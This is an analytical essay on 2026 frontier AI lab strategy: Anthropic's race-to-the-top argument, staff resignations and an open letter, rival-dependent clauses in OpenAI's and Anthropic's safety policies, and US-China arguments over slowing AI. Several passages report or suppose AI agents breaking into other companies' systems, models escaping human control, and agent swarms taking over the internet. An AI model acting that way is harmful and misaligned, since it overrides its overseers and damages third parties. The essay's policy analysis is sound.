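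Supporters can also point out that Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards to apply as models become more capable, in September 2023, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about a year. The two companies may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have responded to the same pressure from governments and researchers. CA23 (2026) makes a more telling concession. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* considers the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

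Most of the other evidence Amodei offered Calvin is about what Anthropic gave up, such as revenue lost to strict safeguards against biological weapons. This evidence helps show that Anthropic means what it says, but not that other companies followed its example. On at least one issue a rival has moved away from Anthropic's position, as Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls on chips, which Anthropic supports.

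Even if competitors do copy Anthropic, it may not have to lead for that to happen. Amodei told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Mowshowitz answers that a company can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first, and that Anthropic's approach draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as toward good practice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei is warning about a race his own company is winning, just as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Amodei's commercial interest gives readers a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't refute his argument.

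### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity to leave, so he did not stand to gain financially from Anthropic's success.

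Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with parts of this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

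*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) examines what that fear does to the people who hold it. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the open letter in late November 2026. He believes the company began from a sincere premise, that the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them, but he worries about where this belief leads.

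If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". This argument makes it easier to justify compromising on a safety principle to stay at the frontier. Zarkesh says he gradually became disturbed by how much it seemed to take for the company to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind.

He thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see progress as desirable even toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He adds that safety policies also gave way to competitive pressure, citing Anthropic's removal of a promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions and its reversal of a decision to stop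 offering "zero data retention", which means not storing customers' data.

Zarkesh then argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because it justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. The more charitable its view becomes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". He argues that individuals are biased in a similar way. Someone who took the job for altruistic reasons finds it painful to consider that the work may do harm, and their biases are harder to notice when colleagues share them. Zarkesh says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

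On balance he finds Anthropic's effect on the world hard to justify. He thinks it sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers models to distill, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He also blames its hawkish views of competitors and of China for holding back cooperation. But he credits the company for its alignment research, its work on regulation and several recent sacrifices.

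The letter's main example is a rival's safety measure. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text, as a step toward a shared way of pacing AI development. Developers usually guard these numbers closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". He admits that OpenAI may favor this measure because it suits its competitive position, and that the losses are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. But he argues that every proposed limit will have flaws and will help some companies more than others, so people who already distrust OpenAI can always find a reasonable objection. He thinks even Anthropic may struggle to separate such objections from its own interests.

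According to 凤凰网, he was annoyed that Amodei gave the disclosure a single sentence in an essay. He thinks it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence. He urges Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking, and asks his former colleagues to meet more people from outside the company.

### Testing Zarkesh's argument

The letter describes an incentive to believe something, but an incentive doesn't make the belief false. Budget rivalry, for example, did not make the Army's and Navy's missile estimates worse than the Air Force's. Zarkesh acknowledges that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical causes, and says that while he worked there OpenAI struck him as somewhat reckless about certain risks. Only evidence about what OpenAI does can show whether Anthropic is right about it.

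Others have similar incentives. OpenAI's Charter would excuse the company from helping competitors it had a low opinion of. Someone who has quit a job has reason to believe it was the right decision, and Zarkesh says his reservations hardened after he left. His hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic may have corrected his old biases, but could also have given him new ones.

Amodei's definition of the race to the top would weaken the argument if Anthropic really worked that way. A developer that stays at the frontier to set an example can think well of its rivals, and to some extent it must, because an example won't influence companies that will never change. But Coxon says Anthropic's staff believe they must get there first, and Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Zarkesh's criticism applies to this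 version of the strategy, and people inside the company may hold both versions at once.

Anthropic's conduct gives mixed evidence. By Zarkesh's own account, it has brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. A company that could justify anything to stay ahead would not have taken these steps. Yet if Karpf is right that Anthropic was winning, it could slow down somewhat without losing its place. A harder test would be whether Anthropic accepted a shared limit that took away its lead and left OpenAI better off.

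The charge that Anthropic sped up the whole field is plausible, but the letter doesn't estimate how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it. Distrust hasn't ruled out all cooperation. The Information (2026) reported in July that the two companies were "quietly teaming up in Washington", although it also called them arch enemies. Companies can lobby together for commercial reasons as well as for safety.

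*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. The closest thing to an answer is Amodei's reply to Calvin about a month earlier, in which he argued that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year far outweighed the failings on Calvin's list. The reply defends Anthropic's own record but doesn't address Zarkesh's question, which was whether the company can judge its competitors fairly.

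## Should a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both take account of their rivals in their written safety policies. OpenAI allows itself to lower some of its requirements if another developer is careless. Anthropic promises to delay dangerous models in certain situations, and whether it is in one of them depends on how capable or careful its competitors are. A claim about a rival can change what either company must do under its own policy, so it matters what evidence each company needs and what it does without that evidence.

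### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model with "High" capability could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

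The adjustment clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to change the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. According to OpenAI's summary of the framework, the company must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework also requires OpenAI to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards remain more protective.

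Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism within a day. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it would stay more protective than the careless developer "to avoid a race to the bottom", but this may be a weak protection. If the rival's safeguards stop 10% of attempts to misuse its model, OpenAI could satisfy the condition by stopping 11%. Any other company with the same rule could do the same, so one careless developer could lead several others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level. The condition on overall risk is the stronger protection.

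Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. Before a release, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including "any public evidence" of how those companies protect them. This step does not require rigorous confirmation or a special announcement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

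The required level of safety is also hard to determine. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. If that is right, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival and still say it had met its normal standard.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended that promise. The company now lists two sets of safeguards for each level of capability. It plans to adopt one set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the other, more demanding set for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following [it] unilaterally".

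Anthropic describes the case for considering rivals' actions as a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so one company's pause might not reduce it. If a careful company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research.

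Anthropic's argument for relaxing its own precautions relies on a prediction about its rivals. The company acknowledged in February that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its promise because of what competitors might do, and in the policy it does not name a careless competitor or estimate how likely the situation is.

In Anthropic's defense, a promise that a company expects to break under pressure is not worth much, and changing it in advance is more honest than abandoning it in a crisis. But a footnote in the October 2024 version of the old policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, much as OpenAI's clause allows. Anthropic could have kept the promise with that exception and waited to see whether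 such a rival appeared.

### The three scenarios in Anthropic's appendix

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8. An appendix describes three scenarios in which Anthropic accepts extra obligations because of what it knows about its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped speed up AI progress dramatically.

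If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction. Here too, it will delay if necessary.

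The remaining scenario also applies to less capable models. If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

| Clause | What the company must establish | What follows | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: careless rival | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, if it meets the other conditions | Requirements stay the same |
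| Anthropic: clear lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic delays until it can argue that the risk is contained | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic: careful competitors | All competitors with such models, or close to them, can argue that the risk is contained | Anthropic delays until it matches them | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic: better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard at similar cost | Anthropic tries to match it | No promise to try |

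The appendix leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. People usually have this case in mind when they argue that a careful company has to keep going.

Anthropic can still choose to pause in such a race. In April, the company clarified in version 3.1 that it may consider pausing even when none of the scenarios applies. In the current text, it goes further and says it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. This gives employees and the public some idea of the company's intentions, but Anthropic could decline to pause without breaking its word.

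Whether a model is highly capable is also a matter of judgment. Anthropic would consider AI progress to have sped up dramatically if it were twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly to the research, and if automation plausibly caused much of the increase. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. That estimate is close to the threshold but measures something different, because the policy concerns overall capabilities and compares progress with a period before AI helped much.

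Other developers have used similar reasoning. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. In its framework from the same month, Meta considered whether a model would make possible a catastrophe that could not otherwise happen. A rival's release of an equally dangerous model could change the answer even if Meta's own model stayed the same.

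### Who decides, and what the public learns

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision about a release and can do so without the advisory group. The board can reverse the decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree that a rival is careless, but OpenAI must announce any adjustment and share supporting information, so outsiders would have some information to check.

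Anthropic has a stricter procedure for cases where it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must explain in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve it themselves.

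Anthropic can redact the public version of the report. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the redactions remove information important to judging the overall risk. But the policy sets no standard of proof for the comparison with competitors and states only that Anthropic should report "what we know". In the appendix, Anthropic also does not separately promise to announce that one of the scenarios applies, or to explain why none does.

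### When the evidence is unclear

The two companies have chosen opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its requirements in place until it can show that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's appendix obliges it to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. Developers keep a great deal secret, so the default may matter more than the scenarios.

A made-up example shows how much. Suppose Anthropic has built a highly capable model, and there is a 50% chance that it is really well ahead. Its rivals are secretive, so whatever the truth is, Anthropic has only a 20% chance of getting clear evidence of it. It could make either of two promises:

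- Delay if there is clear evidence of a lead. This applies 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2).
- Delay unless there is clear evidence that a rival is close. This applies 90% of the time, because the exception covers only the 10% of cases in which a rival is close and Anthropic can show it.

The two promises lead to the same decision whenever the evidence is clear. In the other 80% of cases, one allows Anthropic to continue and the stricter one makes it wait. In half of those unclear cases, or 40% of the total, Anthropic would be waiting with a rival close behind. Whether that would be worse than continuing depends on how careless the rival is and how much the delay would reduce the risk from Anthropic's own model.

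Clear evidence of a lead is likely to be rare. Amodei writes that only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant lead" in the policy. If "soon" means within six months, the promise to delay when ahead would almost never apply.

The promise to match careful competitors has a similar weakness, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. One secretive developer close to the frontier would release Anthropic from the promise, even if every other competitor had excellent safeguards and published them. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It hopes developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety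 work, because otherwise its commitments cannot help prevent a race to the bottom.

The defaults also affect what each company would like to find out. If OpenAI wanted to release a model quickly, it would have a reason to look hard for careless rivals. If Anthropic wanted to avoid a delay, it would have a reason not to look too closely at whether it was ahead. Independent assessments of competitors would help with both problems and leave fewer cases where the default applies.

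### One release under both policies

Suppose a company has a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Its current filters block 60% of attempts to get this help, and another six weeks of work would raise the figure to 95%. A rival has just released an equally capable model with weaker filters. Can the company release its model now?

OpenAI would class the model as High and, in this example, would normally require the 95% filter. To use the adjustment clause, OpenAI would have to test the rival's model, confirm its capability and the weakness of its filters, and work out how much using a 60% filter instead would add to the overall risk.

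That depends on how weak the rival's filters are. Suppose a criminal tries each model once, and the two filters work independently. If the rival blocks 40% of attempts, the criminal gets help 62% of the time when OpenAI uses the strong filter and 76% of the time when it uses the weak one. It would be hard to argue that an increase of 14 percentage points isn't meaningful. If the rival blocks only 2%, the figures are 98.1% and 98.8%, so the weaker filter makes little difference. In misuse cases like this one, the clause would therefore let OpenAI use a much weaker filter only if the rival had almost no safeguards. If OpenAI could not establish how good the rival's filters were, it would have to finish the six weeks of work.

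Anthropic would decide without considering the rival. For models that could help novices make such weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters at least as robust as an earlier version it has deployed. If the 60% filter were less robust than that, Anthropic would have to wait. Under its policy, a competitor's lack of protections is not grounds for lowering Anthropic's, though its board could change the policy.

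Suppose the model can also do the work of the company's entire research staff, and nobody is sure it would stay under human control. OpenAI would class the model as Critical for self-improvement. The company must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The adjustment clause also covers Critical models, though its condition on overall risk is much harder to meet for them. A criminal needs only one unguarded model, so a second may add little danger. But each AI that escapes human control can cause its own catastrophe. If the rival's model has a 10% chance of doing so and OpenAI's has an independent 10% chance, the combined risk is 19%. To meet the condition, OpenAI would have to argue that its model would prevent the rival's catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim than that the rival is careless.

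Anthropic would treat the model as highly capable, so whether it had to delay would depend on its competitors. It would have to delay if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead, or strong evidence that its competitors were careful and that its own precautions did not yet match theirs. If one competitor was close and careless, or Anthropic could not tell whether one was, the appendix would not require it to delay. It could still choose to delay, and if it went ahead mainly because its rivals were just as dangerous, it would need approval from the board and the trust.

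On paper, Anthropic has the stricter policy for the weapons model, and OpenAI has the stricter one for the model that might escape control. The opposite pattern would fit Anthropic's collective-action argument better, because a competitor's lack of safeguards undermines a company's precautions against misuse more than its precautions against losing control of its own model.

### What the companies did in 2026

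Neither company appears to have used these clauses to justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic repeated in July that the situation it feared had not arisen, and it still listed that version of the policy as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment. In May, it described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and its later announcements about new models describe stronger safeguards.

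Both companies also slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It cited its agents' break-in at another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability. It did not give rivals' safety practices as a reason.

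In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By August 2026 it was still promising the revision, though it suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a way to codify its new practices. A company can tighten its safeguards faster than it rewrites its policy, but until it does rewrite the policy, outsiders have no settled text to hold it to.

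In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He did not present the delay as required by the appendix. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

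Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back much. On StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post of Amodei's announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another called the staff transfers a real sacrifice and defended Anthropic's refusal to promise more. This commenter argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% when anyone else does. That follows if stopping means someone else builds it instead, but the commenter offered no evidence for a gap of 20 percentage points.

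These slowdowns are weak evidence of how much a company would be hurt by pausing alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. But they slowed within a few months of each other, so neither gave its main American rival an uninterrupted chance to get ahead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to Ortutay. The price may have risen for other reasons, but investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

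Anthropic still distinguishes the safeguards it will adopt alone from those it wants all developers to adopt. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will on its own try a 14-day wait.

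## How is China used in arguments about regulating and slowing AI?

In arguments about what the American government should do, the careless competitor is usually China, while in a company's safety policy it can be any frontier developer. Speakers describe China as close behind, less careful or authoritarian, and people who describe it the same way can reach opposite conclusions.

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. This claim is about capability, and it supports export controls. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI development was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed.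 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

| Speaker | What the speaker says of China | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabra, December 2025 | It could catch up if it gets advanced chips | Restrict chips |
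| Amodei, January 2026 | It would carry on if democracies slowed | Slowing down is impossible |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | It is close behind, less careful and authoritarian | Build a long lead |
| Johnson, September 2026 | It would gain from an American moratorium | Let companies regulate themselves |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Its compliance would be hard to verify | Slow down, and try to coordinate |
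| Bessent, November 2026 | Its models are dangerous | Keep the American lead |

Only Anthropic and Bessent comment here on how safe Chinese AI is. The other statements are about power, so they would be no stronger or weaker if every Chinese developer tested its models perfectly.

The argument from values also needs evidence. Anthropic argues in its May paper that authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers, and that AI could remove this limit on repression. The people most at risk would be Chinese, so the argument does not by itself show a danger to other countries. To show that danger, Anthropic cites evidence about China's intent rather than its safety practices: Chinese hacking abroad, exports of surveillance technology to other autocracies, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

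Claims about how close China is to the United States in AI can support different policy arguments. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, while Anthropic puts Chinese models only months behind. Both may be right, because Chinese developers also use American chips and copy American models. But a speaker can cite the models to argue that the United States should hurry, or the chips to argue that export controls work.

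### Anthropic's case for a long lead

In its paper, Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will be able to transform economies and the balance of power. It argues that China can neither make enough advanced chips nor buy them legally, but that Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in data centers abroad and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies closed these routes, Anthropic thinks they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The lead could then widen, because developers need computing power to discover better methods and increasingly use their best models to build the next ones.

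A model released in the United States in 2028 would then have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects this gap to make AI safer, partly because a close race pushes companies to skip precautions and makes governments afraid to require them. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, which would give it more leverage.

Anthropic's point about governments is plausible. If American developers had an 18-month lead, Congress could require them all to spend three more months on testing without worrying that a Chinese company would overtake them in the meantime.

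The point about companies is weaker. American frontier developers also compete with each other and, by Amodei's own account, are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-year lead over DeepSeek would not put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Unless the government also limited competition at home, most of the pressure to release models early would remain.

A lead also makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Anthropic values the lead for military and commercial reasons as well, and in its favorable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Each month of extra testing would reduce those benefits, and the paper contains no plan for how many months of the lead to give up. A government that had worked hard to get two years ahead might be reluctant to let its lead shrink to one.

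The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, when American models were probably still only months ahead, so talks can begin without a large lead. Anthropic could answer that the talks achieved little and that a larger lead would have produced more. But a country that is two years behind may regard safety rules as a way of keeping it there. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a lead calms a hostile rival only if it is large enough to make the rival give up, and nobody knows whether 12 to 24 months would be enough.

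### The September dispute

On September 12, four months after the paper, Amodei published his essay on pacing. He proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic would take on its own. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Martin said in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed within a day that AI should slow down.

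Amodei still regarded China as a serious obstacle, but he had become more worried about the danger at home. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to drastically speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He had therefore raised his estimate of a in the formula for total risk, the risk if his own side finishes first, which reduces the benefit of beating a careless rival.

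He had also come to think that extra time would be more useful than in 2023. Researchers would have learned little from a pause then, he argues, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Today's models show many of the problems researchers need to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Whether he is right depends on the size of the lead and what China does. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and develops AI at half its normal speed for a year. It makes six months' worth of progress while China makes twelve, so its lead falls to three months. If chip controls cut China's speed by a third, China makes only eight months' worth and the lead falls to seven months. A second year at these speeds would leave the United States five months ahead with the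 controls and three months behind without them.

If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models as much as Anthropic claims, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and they might slow down somewhat even without new controls. Anthropic's evidence about distillation therefore weakens the claim that China would continue at full speed whatever the United States did.

Critics attacked Anthropic's AI slowdown plan from opposite sides. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) said it would help Beijing. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and quoted his remark to CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China".

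On September 13, President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). In posts that week, which Leavy defends, Trump argued that whoever wins in AI wins overall.

Trump was making two separate arguments, that the dangers won't happen and that the country must win the race with China. Only the second depends on China, because slowing down to prevent dangers that won't happen would be pointless even without a rival. The best defense of the second argument is that AI may decide which country is militarily stronger, and a president cannot rely on a rival's restraint. A country that slowed down because of a false alarm might never regain its lead. But if Amodei is right about the danger, the country could win the race and still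 suffer the catastrophe, so the argument about winning works only with some answer to the safety concerns.

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He preferred product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, to government approval of models. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fears were "becoming a panic".

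Sacks was right that companies can slow down without permission. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Liability also has advantages over requiring approval. Officials do not have to decide in advance which models are safe, and a company that takes fewer precautions can expect to pay more.

But the companies wanted to slow down together, which is harder. Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell that week. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Liability would help less with the largest risks, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it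 owns. American courts would also have little power over a developer in China.

Sacks's position is hard to reconcile with Trump's. If a slowdown would hand victory to China, the government should be alarmed when companies slow down voluntarily, rather than let them do so as much as they like. But Sacks may have expected the companies not to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reads his remarks as a challenge to the companies' sincerity.

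Trump also used China's supposed agreement as an argument against new rules. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington on September 24, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also" (Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Xi may have wanted safeguards but not a binding agreement, so Trump could have been right about China's negotiating position. But his remark gave the public a misleading idea of what Xi was asking for.

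### Race talk as a case against regulation

Johnson objects that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. This is an example of what the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in the 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safety rules and winning the AI race. Each country removes rules because it fears the other will get ahead, and both end up more exposed to the same dangers.

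Abiri argues that deregulation cannot produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread quickly. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Anthropic would reply that the gap narrowed because China evaded chip controls and copied American models, and that better enforcement could widen it again. Two models with similar test scores may also differ in important ways in what they can do. Still, if leads disappear within months, a country that loses one because of regulation may not lose much.

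Abiri also denies that deregulation speeds up innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. This is a good answer to the claim that all regulation slows an industry down, but a particular AI rule could still do so. A rule that requires six more weeks of testing may delay a model by six weeks, and the rule's supporters have to argue that the delay is worth it.

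Finally, Abiri argues that weaker rules make a country less secure because they give adversaries better tools for spreading false information, put biological weapons within reach of more people and eventually guarantee the release of AI that nobody can control. "Guarantee" is too strong, because companies can keep safeguards that the law does not require, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Opponents of regulation can also reply that American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so a criminal could use a Chinese model instead. But if American models are several months ahead, each new dangerous ability appears in them first, and for those months American rules would cover every model that has it. This objection therefore weakens as the American lead grows.

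Other critics reject the idea of a race altogether. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to a zero-sum story in which the first country to build something like AGI wins by using its advantage for strategic gain. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he adds, there would be little reason to assume that the United States could still control it.

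Anthropic partly agrees, writing that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and describing the competition as a continuing struggle for advantage. This view makes it harder to justify skipping precautions for a final sprint. However, the company also describes 2026 as a possible "breakaway opportunity".

The best reply to Bauschard is that even a temporary lead can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws. A lead of a few months is useful in a case like this, though much less so if nobody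 uses the time to make repairs.

### Beijing's version of the argument

Before the September summit, PBS News wrote in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that the United States and China each see the other as the problem. Chinese state media describe American calls for restraint as a bid for market dominance. According to Qi, Chinese experts similarly believe that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China.

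Some evidence supports the charge. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, American AI is the backbone of the world economy, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Amodei promises that pacing would not mean giving up commercial advantage. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants both safety and market share.

The evidence does not show that the safety concern is a pretense. The companies proposed limits on themselves, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. It is also unclear whether a slowdown would favor American companies. Leavy calls the same plan a gift to China because China, which is behind, could catch up while the United States waits. Each accusation fits a different part of Amodei's program, because slower American development would help Chinese companies while tighter chip controls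 would hurt them.

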